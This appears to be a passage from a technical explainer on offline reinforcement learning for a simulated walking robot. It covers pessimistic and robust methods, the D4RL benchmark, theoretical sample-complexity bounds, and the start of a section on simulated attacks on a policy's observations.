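# How offline reinforcement learning policies hold up under changed physics, noisy observations and real hardware

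## Offline learning, pessimism and the ways deployment differs from the data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards to control something, such as a robot or a game character. In the usual online form, the program tries actions, observes the results and collects new experience throughout training. In offline reinforcement learning, it receives a fixed set of experience recorded from a person or another controller, and has to learn the best behaviour it can without any new interaction. This is useful where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but records of what physicians did already exist.

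A policy trained offline may be deployed in conditions that differ from its training data. The floor may be more slippery, a sensor may have drifted, or a motor may have weakened. Most offline methods are designed to be pessimistic about whatever the data doesn't cover, but this pessimism doesn't necessarily protect a robot against such changes. Explaining when it does requires some terminology.

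### A walking robot

Walker2d is a two-legged robot, confined to a vertical plane, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its state *s* consists of the height and lean of its torso, the angles of its joints, and how fast all of these are changing. The controller picks an action *a*, which consists of six torques, one for each hip, knee and ankle. The dynamics, written P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), are the physical rule that turns the state and action into the next state *s′*. The robot also earns a reward *r*, mostly for moving forward, and the episode ends early if it falls.

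A transition is one record of the form (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), and a typical dataset holds about a million of them. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number slightly below 1. The behaviour policy is the policy, person or controller that produced the recordings. Coverage is how much of the state-action space the dataset contains, and the nominal dynamics are the physics during recording.

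Most of the methods below revolve around the Q-function. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

so the value of a step is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. A learning algorithm represents Q with a neural network, computes the right-hand side from recorded transitions, and adjusts the network until the left side agrees. Meanwhile it shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q.

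### Why untried actions look good

The problem is on the right-hand side of that equation. The next state *s′* comes from the dataset, but π(*s′*) is the action the *new* policy would take there. The network outputs a value for that action even if the dataset contains nothing like it.

Suppose that in some mid-stride posture the recordings contain only moderate knee torques, worth about 50. Ten violent kicks are also possible but were never tried, and each is really worth 10 because the robot falls. The network's estimates for the kicks range from −40 to 60 and are correct on average, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses the kick rated 60. That 60 then enters the training target for the previous step, and the error spreads backwards through the gait. In online learning, the robot would try the kick, fall over, and revise the estimate. Offline, as Levine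 and colleagues explain, this correction never happens and the errors accumulate over training.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error and tested for it on Hopper, a one-legged relative of the walker. They trained DDPG, a standard online algorithm, offline on several datasets. In one set-up, one agent learned online while a second agent, with the same algorithm, learned from the same transitions but never chose an action itself. The second agent did much worse in every trial. The value estimates were still unstable with more varied data, a million transitions from a deliberately noisy training run. When trained on a million transitions from an expert, the offline agent soon drifted away from the expert's actions and failed to learn.

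Training for longer makes matters worse. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, in which the return rises and then falls sharply during training. Enlarging the dataset generally doesn't prevent the fall, even though it looks like overfitting.

### Pessimism

The common solution is pessimism, also called conservatism, a training rule that lowers the estimated value of poorly covered actions or keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. In the example above, the rule would either lower the kick's estimate from 60 to below 50 or prevent the policy from choosing the kick. The standard algorithms differ mainly in where they apply pessimism.

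Some apply it to the policy. Behaviour cloning is the limiting case: it copies the recorded actions by supervised learning and ignores reward, so its quality depends heavily on whoever produced the data. BCQ, the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, trains a generative model to suggest actions like those on record for the current state, adjusts them slightly, and lets the Q-function choose among them. TD3+BC is simpler still. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the online algorithm TD3 and added a cloning term to its policy update. For a recorded state *s* and action *a*, let *â* be the action that the policy itself would choose in *s*. Training adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the dataset:

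$$\lambda\, Q(s,\hat{a}) - (\hat{a}-a)^2$$

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, the second favours actions close to the recorded one, and λ sets the balance between them. The only other change is to normalise the states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as a strong baseline.

Other methods change the value estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces CQL, which adds a penalty that pushes Q down on actions the policy favours and up on actions in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. It estimates the value of a state by an asymmetric average over its recorded actions, in which (at a setting of 0.9) errors above the estimate weigh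 nine times as much as errors below it. It then clones the recorded actions, with extra weight on the better ones. Ensemble penalties use several Q-functions trained on the same data. These tend to agree where the data are dense and diverge where the data are sparse, so the algorithm takes the lowest estimate or subtracts a multiple of the spread.

Model-based methods apply the penalty to the reward. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a model of the dynamics from the dataset and trains the policy on transitions the model generates. It reduces each reward by an amount proportional to the model's estimated error, which discourages the policy from entering regions where the model is likely to be inaccurate.

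The ensembles and the model penalty are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the environment that more data could remove. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes this uncertainty in terms of the many environments that could have produced the same dataset, which differ only in states and actions outside it. The paper gives the example of a driver learning a city from recorded trips, nearly all of them on main roads. A side street might be faster or might be blocked. A naive learner takes the side street because the few recorded trips there were quick, while a pessimistic learner stays on the main road.

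The theory behind CQL guarantees, under its assumptions, that the policy's estimated value doesn't exceed its true value under the dynamics that produced the data. If the floor under a walker turns to ice, its real return can fall far below this conservative estimate without contradicting the theorem. Kumar and colleagues also observe that training never evaluates the Q-function at states missing from the data, so unfamiliar states don't disturb learning, but the policy may still encounter them at test time.

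### D4RL and its score

Researchers compare these methods mostly on D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released. For Walker2d and its relatives the datasets differ in who did the walking:

- *Random* comes from a policy with random initial weights. On the walker this means a great deal of falling over.
- *Medium* comes from a partly trained policy. Fu and colleagues ran soft actor-critic (SAC, an online algorithm), stopped it early, and recorded a million transitions from the result.
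- *Medium-replay* contains everything that the learner experienced on its way to the medium level. For the walker that is only 100,930 transitions, but they range from flailing to half-competent walking.
- *Medium-expert* mixes medium and expert data in equal parts, two million transitions in all.
- *Expert* comes from a fully trained policy.

The higher-quality datasets in this list don't necessarily cover more situations. An expert seldom stumbles, so expert recordings should contain few recoveries from a stumble, while the messier medium-replay set may contain plenty. This difference could matter a lot for a robot that stumbles because of a weak knee.

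Raw returns differ in scale from robot to robot, so D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. On Walker2d the expert's return is 4592.3 and the random return is close to zero. BEAR, an early method that keeps its actions within the range of the recorded ones, earned 2717.0 after training on the medium dataset. Dividing 2717.0 by 4592.3 gives about 59, and the score that Fu and colleagues report is 59.1. For comparison, SAC with no pessimism at all, trained on the same dataset, earned 44.2, a score of about 1. This is the algorithm that supplied the expert when it could learn online. So extrapolation error is no technicality on this robot, and pessimism buys a great deal. (More good data doesn't always buy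 more, though: on medium-expert, BEAR's score fell to 40.1.)

The benchmark evaluates policies in the same simulator that generated its data, a compromise that keeps testing inexpensive and repeatable. A score of 80 therefore measures performance only under the nominal dynamics. The reference points for 0 and 100 also come from that simulator. If an experimenter makes the torso heavier and a policy's score falls from 80 to 40, part of the drop may reflect a harder task, on which a newly trained expert would also score below 100. The drop is hard to interpret without results from such an expert, or at least from another method, under the same change.

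### How deployment departs from the data

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) distinguish training-time robustness from test-time robustness. Training-time robustness is the ability to learn from a corrupted dataset. Test-time robustness, the concern from here on, is the ability to cope with a deployment environment that differs from the training environment. The environment can differ in several ways, and a policy that copes with one may well fail at another.

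The mildest form occurs even when the environment stays the same. The learned policy differs from the behaviour policy, so it visits different states. The walker takes a slightly longer stride, lands leaning further forward, and has to act from a posture that the dataset doesn't contain. Errors then compound. Levine and colleagues cite a result for cloning a perfect teacher: if the copy errs with probability ε on recorded states, the best available bound on its mistakes over *H* steps grows as *H*²ε. The bound grows as *H*ε for a learner that can collect new labelled states by running its own policy. With ε at one in a thousand and an episode of 1,000 steps, the worst case is a mistake at every step for the first learner and about one mistake in total for the second.

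Fujimoto and Gu compared each trained policy's worst result in ten evaluation episodes with its average, in the unchanged simulator. Results hardly varied between episodes for policies trained with online TD3, but varied widely for those from every offline algorithm they tried. A robot can therefore fall in some episodes even when its policy has a respectable average. The offline algorithms included their own TD3+BC, whose policy is deterministic, so random action choice can't be the cause. They suspect, but did not prove, that the policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data.

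Keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy should help with this. If the two policies' action distributions differ by at most ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of difference between distributions), the distributions of the states they visit differ by at most the order of ε/(1−γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this multiplies ε by 10,000, so the bound is very loose, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that both policies run under the same physics.

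An observation perturbation changes the policy's input but not the true state, the physics or the right action. For example, a drifting tilt sensor might report that an upright walker is leaning five degrees forward, and the policy would throw the torso backwards to correct it. A policy that responds smoothly to small differences in its input has a fair chance of handling such errors.

An action perturbation changes the command between the policy's output and its execution. Ayabe and colleagues write the executed action as

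$$a' = a + \delta \odot a$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element, so each joint has its own error. If the entry of δ for the right knee is −0.3, that knee delivers 70 percent of the torque that the policy asked for. Smoothness is not enough in this case. The policy sees the true state perfectly well and would have to choose *different* torques to get the same walk, and the dataset contains no example of anyone compensating for a weak knee.

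A dynamics shift is a difference between the nominal dynamics and those at deployment, such as a torso 20 percent heavier or a floor with half the friction. The same torques in the same posture now lead to a different next state. Formally, any action perturbation of this kind is also a dynamics shift, because the policy's command no longer has its old effect. But not every dynamics shift is an action perturbation, since in general no adjustment of the torques can reproduce the effect of a more slippery floor. The literature doesn't separate the two consistently. Ayabe and colleagues, for instance, count mismatched friction as an action perturbation. The robust Markov decision process is a formal framework for changed dynamics, in which a policy's score is its worst result over a set of possible dynamics.

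Moving a policy from simulator to hardware combines all of these differences. A physical walker's joints have play, its torques arrive late, its tilt sensor is noisy, and its feet grip some patches of floor better than others. Together these push it into postures that the simulator never produced. Roboticists call the combination the reality gap. When the walker falls, it can be very hard to tell which part of the gap was responsible. Offline learning can avoid the simulator by using data recorded on the machine itself. The recordings reflect the real joints and sensors, but only as they were when the data was recorded, and joints can later wear and floor surfaces can change.

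### The question for the evidence

Does distrust of unfamiliar actions during training produce robust behaviour in an unfamiliar world?

There is a decent case that pessimism helps a policy cope with changed physics. A pessimistic policy keeps to a gait that has already worked for the behaviour policy, and it avoids manoeuvres that succeed only under the exact physics. Actions that are risky under the physics in the data are probably also risky when the physics changes slightly.

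Ayabe and colleagues suggest that conservative training may backfire, because it ties the policy to data that contain no adaptation to the disturbance. For example, a walker that has learned to do only what the behaviour policy did knows only the recoveries that policy happened to need.

The disagreement arises largely because pessimism measures distance from the data. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the real environment is one of those that could have produced the dataset, so all the danger lies outside the recordings. A dynamics shift breaks that assumption. On an icy floor, even the most ordinary step in the dataset, one with thousands of near-identical copies, has a new outcome. Every model in an ensemble gives nearly the same estimate for that step, so the penalty is close to zero even though the estimate is wrong.

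## What theory guarantees when the dynamics change

Another million recordings of a walker on a dry floor would help a pessimistic method estimate more precisely how well the walker does on dry floors, but they would provide no information about ice. A guarantee that covers ice requires an assumption about how much the floor might change, and robust theory includes that assumption in its definition of a policy's value.

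### Two lower bounds

Let *P*⁰ be the nominal dynamics, and let $V^{\pi}_{P}$ be the expected return of policy π under dynamics *P*. As in the guarantee for CQL, a pessimistic method's estimate satisfies, with high probability,

$$\hat{V}^{\pi} \le V^{\pi}_{P^0}$$

The penalty for limited data typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*(*s*, *a*), where *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of transitions in the dataset from state *s* and action *a*. With unlimited data, the penalty vanishes and the estimate rises to the true value under *P*⁰.

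A robust method works with a different quantity:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{rob}} = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P}$$

The robust value $V^{\pi}_{\text{rob}}$ is the policy's worst expected return over the uncertainty set 𝒰, which contains all dynamics within a stated distance, the radius, of *P*⁰. If the deployed dynamics belong to 𝒰, the policy's expected return is at least $V^{\pi}_{\text{rob}}$. The radius describes how far the dynamics might change, so collecting more data doesn't shrink it. Even a robust learner that knew *P*⁰ exactly would plan for the worst dynamics in 𝒰.

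### The robust Bellman operator

The robust Bellman operator *T* changes the ordinary Q-function update in one place. It replaces the expected value of the next state with the lowest expectation that the uncertainty set allows:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here 𝒰(*s*, *a*) contains the permitted distributions of the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and *b* ranges over the actions available in that next state. An algorithm can start from any table of Q-values and apply *T* repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so the table converges to the optimal robust Q-function. Taking the highest-valued action in every state then gives the policy with the highest worst-case expected return.

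This formula takes the minimum one step at a time, which is valid if the set is rectangular, meaning that the dynamics at each state-action pair can vary independently of those at every other pair. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the worst case over a whole episode then splits into worst cases for the individual steps. For arbitrary sets, the problem can be NP-hard, as *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) points out, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for all of them.

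Rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve, but it describes real floors poorly. Real ice is slippery under both feet. A rectangular set that allows for ice also allows a floor that is slippery under the left foot and dry under the right, or one whose friction depends on the torques the walker has just chosen, so the robust policy has to prepare for those floors too.

The set also depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions of the next state. Three measures are common:

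- *Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of 0.25 lets a quarter of the probability move anywhere.
- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of log(*P*/*P*⁰), weighted by *P*. It is infinite if *P* allows an outcome that is impossible under *P*⁰. A KL set can therefore make rare falls common, but it can't introduce a fall that never happens under the nominal dynamics.
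- *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. Tilting the torso by one extra degree costs little, and throwing it to the ground costs a lot.

The choice of distance matters a great deal in a simulator such as MuJoCo, where the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so the nominal distribution is a single point. Making the torso 20 percent heavier moves that point slightly. The KL divergence between the old and new points is infinite, so no KL set contains the heavier torso. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, so a total variation set that contains the heavier torso also contains every possible dynamics. A Wasserstein set based on ordinary physical distance can include it at a small radius. Learned models usually predict a spread of next states, which softens the problem, but whether a set includes the heavier torso then depends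 on how wide that spread is. Most of the sample-size results below nevertheless use total variation or KL.

### An illustrative example with two actions

In a made-up example, a learner chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Action B always gives a reward of 8. The dataset contains 100 trials of each action, with 95 successes for A, and the pessimistic penalty is 6 divided by the square root of the number of trials.

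Pessimism scores A at 9.5 − 0.6 = 8.9 and B at 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, so it picks A. With 10,000 trials of each, the penalty falls to 0.06 and the scores rise to 9.44 and 7.94. A still leads by 1.5 and the margin of error is a tenth as large, so the extra data strengthens the case for A. A is the better action as long as nothing changes.

With a total variation set of radius 0.25, restricted for now to outcomes that appear in the data, the worst case for A moves 0.25 of the probability from success to failure, which leaves 0.70 × 10 = 7.0. B has only one recorded outcome, so its worst case is still 8.0. The robust learner picks B, which is the better choice if A's success rate at deployment drops below 0.8.

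A pessimistic learner can also choose B. Suppose the dataset had contained only four trials of A, all successful (which happens about 81 percent of the time). A's average would be 10 and its penalty 3, giving it a score of 7.0, below B's 7.4. The policy would be robust to a decline in A, but only by accident, because the learner would be avoiding A for lack of data, and more data would reverse the choice.

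Robustness alone has the opposite weakness. After A succeeds four times out of four, the data contain no failures for the worst-case calculation to weight more heavily, so A's robust score is 10.0 and the learner picks A. The table also includes a learner that combines both kinds of caution by subtracting the same penalty from the robust score.

| Data | Pessimism only | Robustness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
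| 4 trials of A (all successful), 100 of B | A 7.0, B 7.4: picks B | A 10.0, B 8.0: picks A | A 7.0, B 7.4: picks B |
| 100 trials of each | A 8.9, B 7.4: picks A | A 7.0, B 8.0: picks B | A 6.4, B 7.4: picks B |
| 10,000 trials of each | A 9.44, B 7.94: picks A | A 7.0, B 8.0: picks B | A 6.94, B 7.94: picks B |

The robust choice here depends on the restriction to recorded outcomes. If B could also yield 0, a radius of 0.25 would reduce its worst case to 0.75 × 8 = 6.0, and the robust choice would be A again. A KL set imposes the restriction automatically. With 100 trials each, a KL radius of about 0.32 gives A the same worst case of 7.0, and no KL radius can lower B's worst case.

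### Double pessimism

A robust learner still has to estimate *P*⁰ from limited data, and an error there shifts the centre of the whole uncertainty set. Blanchet and colleagues' answer is to take the worst case twice. They score each policy by

$$J(\pi) = \min_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}} \; \min_{\tilde{P} \in \Phi(P)} V^{\pi}_{\tilde{P}}$$

and choose the policy with the highest score. The outer minimum runs over a confidence region, which contains every model that fits the dataset nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The inner minimum runs over Φ(*P*), the uncertainty set around each candidate *P*. The confidence region shrinks as data accumulate, but the sets inside it keep their radius.

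Their guarantee also needs the right data. Ordinary pessimistic theory requires partial coverage: the dataset must contain the states and actions that the best policy visits, though not all the others. Blanchet and colleagues require robust partial coverage. The dataset must contain what the best *robust* policy would visit under every dynamics in the uncertainty set, even though all the recordings come from the nominal dynamics. They measure this with a coefficient, the largest value over the set (and over the steps of an episode) of

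$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{b}}\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{P}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $d^{b}$ is how often each state-action pair occurs under the behaviour policy, and $d^{\pi^*}_{P}$ is how often it would occur if the best robust policy ran under dynamics *P*. If some permitted dynamics would take that policy to a pair that the behaviour policy never reaches, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

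This condition is quite demanding for the walker, because data recorded on a dry floor must include the postures a careful walker would end up in on ice. Messy medium-replay data is more likely to meet it than expert data.

When the condition holds, the theorem bounds the gap between the learned policy's worst-case return and the best achievable worst-case return. The bound shrinks as 1/√*n* for *n* recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times the data. It grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient and, for total variation sets, with the square of the episode length *H*. For KL sets, the bound has a further factor exponential in *H*. Earlier robust offline methods mostly needed full coverage, meaning data on every state-action pair.

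The procedure's weakness is computational, because it has to search over all policies, all models in the confidence region and all perturbations of each model. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that it relies on strong oracles, which are subroutines that nobody knows how to implement. Designers can use double pessimism in this general form as a goal, but they can't run it on a robot.

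### Penalised robust value iteration

A year earlier, Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combined the two kinds of caution in an algorithm that does run, at least for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It first estimates the nominal dynamics by counting how often each next state followed each state-action pair. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first, and computes

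$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \max\left\{ r(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\hat{V}(s')\right] - b(s,a),\; 0 \right\}$$

The set $\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(s,a)$ contains all next-state distributions within KL radius σ of the counted one. Minimising over all of them sounds expensive, but a standard duality argument reduces it to a search over a single number. The term *b*(*s*, *a*) is the penalty for thin data, and leaving out constants and logarithms it is

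$$b(s,a) \approx \frac{H}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat{P}_{\min}(s,a)\, N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat{P}_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive estimated probability of any next state. The penalty is at most *H*, the largest possible return when each reward is at most 1, and it equals *H* for any state-action pair missing from the dataset.

The two-action example helps explain why $\hat{P}_{\min}$ appears. A KL worst case makes rare bad outcomes more likely, so the robust value of A depends heavily on the five recorded failures, and five events give a poor estimate even in a dataset of a hundred. Shi and Chi stress that the penalty from ordinary offline learning doesn't carry over, because the robust value depends nonlinearly on the nominal probabilities.

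Their main result is a sample complexity, the number of recorded transitions that suffices to come within ε of the best worst-case return. Up to constants and logarithms, and for small ε, it is

$$\frac{S\, C_{\text{rob}}\, H^{5}}{P_{\min}\, \sigma^{2}\, \varepsilon^{2}}$$

where *S* is the number of states, $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy meets under the nominal dynamics, and $C_{\text{rob}}$ is a coverage coefficient. Like Blanchet and colleagues' version, $C_{\text{rob}}$ compares what the robust policy would visit under any permitted dynamics with what the recordings contain. If the dataset covers all pairs evenly, it is at most the number of actions.

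Shi and Chi also prove lower bounds on the amount of data any algorithm needs. For a radius close to log(1/$P_{\min}$), the lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with *H*³ in place of *H*⁵. Their algorithm is therefore within a factor of *H*² of the best possible, which is what "near-optimal" in the title means. That radius is extreme, though, because at exactly log(1/$P_{\min}$) the set includes dynamics in which the rarest outcome happens every time. For radii below about 1/*H*, the lower bound is only $S C_{\text{rob}} H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Substituting σ = 1/*H* into the upper bound gives $S C_{\text{rob}} H^7/(P_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, which is larger by a factor of *H*³/$P_{\min}$. So for small changes of physics, the kind a designer might most plausibly expect, the theory leaves largely unsettled how much data robustness requires.

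Robust offline learning may require far more data than ordinary offline learning. For discounted problems, the best ordinary sample-size bound is of order $S C/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, and the robust one is of order $S C_{\text{rob}}/(P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the rarest outcome has probability $P_{\min} = 0.05$ and the radius $\sigma$ is 0.32, the robust bound is roughly 20,000 times larger, before counting any difference between the two coverage coefficients. Some of that gap may come from a loose proof, since Shi and Chi's lower bounds apply only to radii much smaller or much larger than this one.

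### Robust formulations that produce ordinary pessimism

Some methods use the mathematics of robustness without aiming at a changed world. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, apply the robust Bellman operator repeatedly, just as a robust method would. But they let the radius depend on the data. For total variation it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{N(s,a)}}$$

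with a maximum of 1, as long as the number of states *S* exceeds a logarithmic term. The set therefore shrinks around the estimated dynamics as trials accumulate. With high probability it still contains *P*⁰, so the worst case over the set is a lower bound on the value under *P*⁰. That is the ordinary pessimistic guarantee.

In the two-action example, replacing the penalty with a total variation set of radius 0.6/√*n* gives A exactly the same pessimistic scores as before. With 100 trials the radius is 0.06, and A's worst case is (0.95 − 0.06) × 10 = 8.9. A's worst case is 9.44 with 10,000 trials and 7.0 with four successes out of four. B's is 7.52 after 100 trials, slightly above its earlier 7.4. The set has to include failures that never occurred in the data, because four successes don't show that failure is impossible. Panaganti and colleagues handle the same problem for KL sets by adding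 one imaginary observation of every next state, so that no outcome has an estimated probability of zero. They also give a Wasserstein version, but it treats all pairs of different states as equally far apart, which makes it the same as total variation.

They tested the total variation version on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid where an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. With partial data from a behaviour policy that mixed optimal and random actions, their method learned the optimal policy from about 4,000 samples. Plain value iteration on the estimated dynamics did not, even with 100,000. Two methods with conventional penalties did about as well as theirs, one slightly better and one worse. The experiment is good evidence that a shrinking uncertainty set works as a form of pessimism, but it didn't test dynamics shift because the ice was equally slippery in the data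 and in the test.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, pursue a similar idea with neural networks. RAMBO stands for robust adversarial model-based offline reinforcement learning. It treats learning as a game between the policy and a learned model of the environment. The policy tries to raise its return inside the model, and the model changes so as to lower it. The model may only choose among dynamics that satisfy

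$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{TV}\left(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)^{2}\right] \le \xi$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the model that best fits the dataset 𝒟, TV is the total variation distance, and the average runs over recorded state-action pairs. Away from the data the constraint has no force.

Training alternates between the two players, the policy and the model. The policy update uses a mixture of recorded and generated transitions. The model update makes next states and rewards that are worse than the Q-function's estimate more likely, while keeping predictions of the recorded transitions accurate. For the walker, the model can then predict that an untried violent kick ends in a fall, since no recorded transition shows otherwise. Unlike MOPO's reward penalty, this method doesn't need an estimate of the model's error, which can be unreliable with neural networks.

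RAMBO doesn't guarantee performance under changed physics, despite its name. Rigter and colleagues assume that the dataset comes from the true environment, and the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's true value only because that environment very probably belongs to the set of well-fitting models. An icy version of the environment doesn't belong to the set, because a model of it would mispredict thousands of recorded steps. RAMBO's worst case accounts only for uncertainty about one fixed environment, as does Ghosh and colleagues' alternative of averaging over the plausible environments. A RAMBO policy may still walk on ice, perhaps because it avoids precarious movements, but only an experiment could show this.

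### Beyond finite tables

Walker2d has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can't count visits to each one. One extension that still allows proofs describes each state-action pair by *d* features. In Liu and Xu's 2024 paper, the features are non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the next-state distribution is a weighted mixture of *d* unknown component distributions. The uncertainty set perturbs these components rather than each state-action pair's distribution separately, so an algorithm only has to compute *d* worst cases at each step and can combine them with the known weights.

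Liu and Xu prove that their first algorithm, DRPVI, comes within order $dH^2/\sqrt{K}$ of the best worst-case return, given *K* recorded episodes and adequate coverage. A concurrent method, DROP, has the same bound. Their second algorithm, VA-DRPVI, also takes into account how variable the outcomes are, which improves the bound to

$$\frac{dH \min\{1/\rho,\, H\}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

for a total variation radius of ρ. An accompanying lower bound shows that this method is within a factor of about √*d* of the best possible. In both cases the bound depends on how well the data cover the features that the robust policy would encounter under the *worst* dynamics in the set, where the corresponding non-robust bounds involve only the nominal dynamics. The authors conclude that approximating value functions is probably harder in robust offline learning than in the standard kind.

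Their 2025 paper tries to keep impossible transitions out of the uncertainty set. It assumes that the designer knows several basic modes of the dynamics and is unsure only about their proportions. For example, an engineer might know how the walker moves on a dry floor and on ice, and treat any real floor as a blend of the two. The uncertainty set then contains only blends near the nominal one. In an example with three possible next states, these blends form a short line segment. The smallest ordinary total variation set that covers this segment also includes a region around it, most of which consists of transitions that no blend can produce.

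For total variation, Liu and Xu obtain a bound of order $dH^2C/\sqrt{K}$, where *C* again measures coverage. Their KL bound, like Blanchet and colleagues', contains a factor exponential in the episode length. The general algorithm uses double pessimism and is computationally intractable, so they also built two tractable approximations. In numerical experiments, the policies learned by these approximations withstood changes in the environment better than those learned by non-robust algorithms.

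These results rely on linear assumptions that the neural networks in CQL and TD3+BC don't satisfy. Robust fitted Q-iteration is closer to ordinary practice because it combines the robust operator with neural networks.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

Every robust guarantee above depends on an uncertainty set that the designer chooses. Shi and Chi's algorithm takes σ as an input, and Blanchet and colleagues' takes the whole rule Φ. The dataset can't supply either, because recordings from one environment don't show how much the next one will differ. In the two-action example, the robust choice switches from A to B when the radius passes 0.15, and even a billion trials under the nominal dynamics wouldn't show whether the radius should be above or below that value. Recordings from several floors or several copies of the robot would help, but the standard formulation has only one nominal environment.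 Liu and Xu (2025) write that the approach's effectiveness "heavily hinges" on designing the set from prior knowledge of the dynamics.

If the radius is too small, the deployed dynamics lie outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is too large, performance is lost to precautions against changes that won't happen. Choosing B when A keeps its 95 percent success rate loses 1.5 per decision.

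The loss in performance can be far greater over a long episode. Suppose a total variation set allows an extra probability ρ of falling at every step of the walk. In the worst case, the walker then falls after about 1/ρ steps on average, whatever the policy does, which is also the intuition behind the 1/ρ in VA-DRPVI's bound. In a 1,000-step episode, the walker therefore plans as though it had only about four steps left when ρ is 0.25, and about 100 when ρ is 0.01. A radius that looks moderate for a single decision can shorten the planning horizon so much that the robot gains little from walking well. Both of Liu and Xu's papers make the related criticism that rectangular sets can contain transitions that would never occur in reality, and so lead to overly conservative policies.

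A robust Markov decision process assumes that the policy sees the true state, so its guarantees don't cover observation perturbations such as a drifting tilt sensor, however large the radius of the uncertainty set.

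## Simulated attacks on what the policy observes

Most of the evidence on observation errors comes from simulated attacks, in which an experimenter falsifies the readings that reach the policy but leaves the robot and its physics unchanged. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) started with a CQL policy trained on the walker's medium dataset. They shifted recorded states slightly in whatever direction changed the policy's action most, then used CQL's Q-function to compute the value of each recorded action in the shifted state. These values differed from the originals, and the gap widened as the shifts grew, even though nearly identical postures should be worth about the same. When the researchers ran the policy with shifted readings, even small shifts cut its return significantly.

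CQL's loss does not compare a state's value with the values of neighbouring states, so the learned value function can change sharply between data points. A policy trained to maximise that function can then change its action abruptly when an observation changes slightly.

### Three attacks and two ways to search

Yang and colleagues rescale each of the walker's 17 readings to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. An attack of scale ε can then replace the true state *s* with any *ŝ* in the set

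$$\mathbb{B}(s,\epsilon) = \left\{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\right\}$$

so it can move every reading by up to ε, in either direction, at every time step. If the torso's lean has a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the recordings, ε = 0.1 allows an error of one degree. Researchers call this set a ball, although with this measure of distance it is really a 17-dimensional cube. They use three attacks:

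- *Random* draws *ŝ* uniformly from the ball.
- *Action difference* picks the *ŝ* at which the policy's action distribution differs most from its distribution at *s*. The measure is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions.
- *Lowest Q* picks the *ŝ* that minimises *Q*(*s*, π(*ŝ*)), the value of responding to the false reading while in the true state. For an ensemble, Q is the average over its members.

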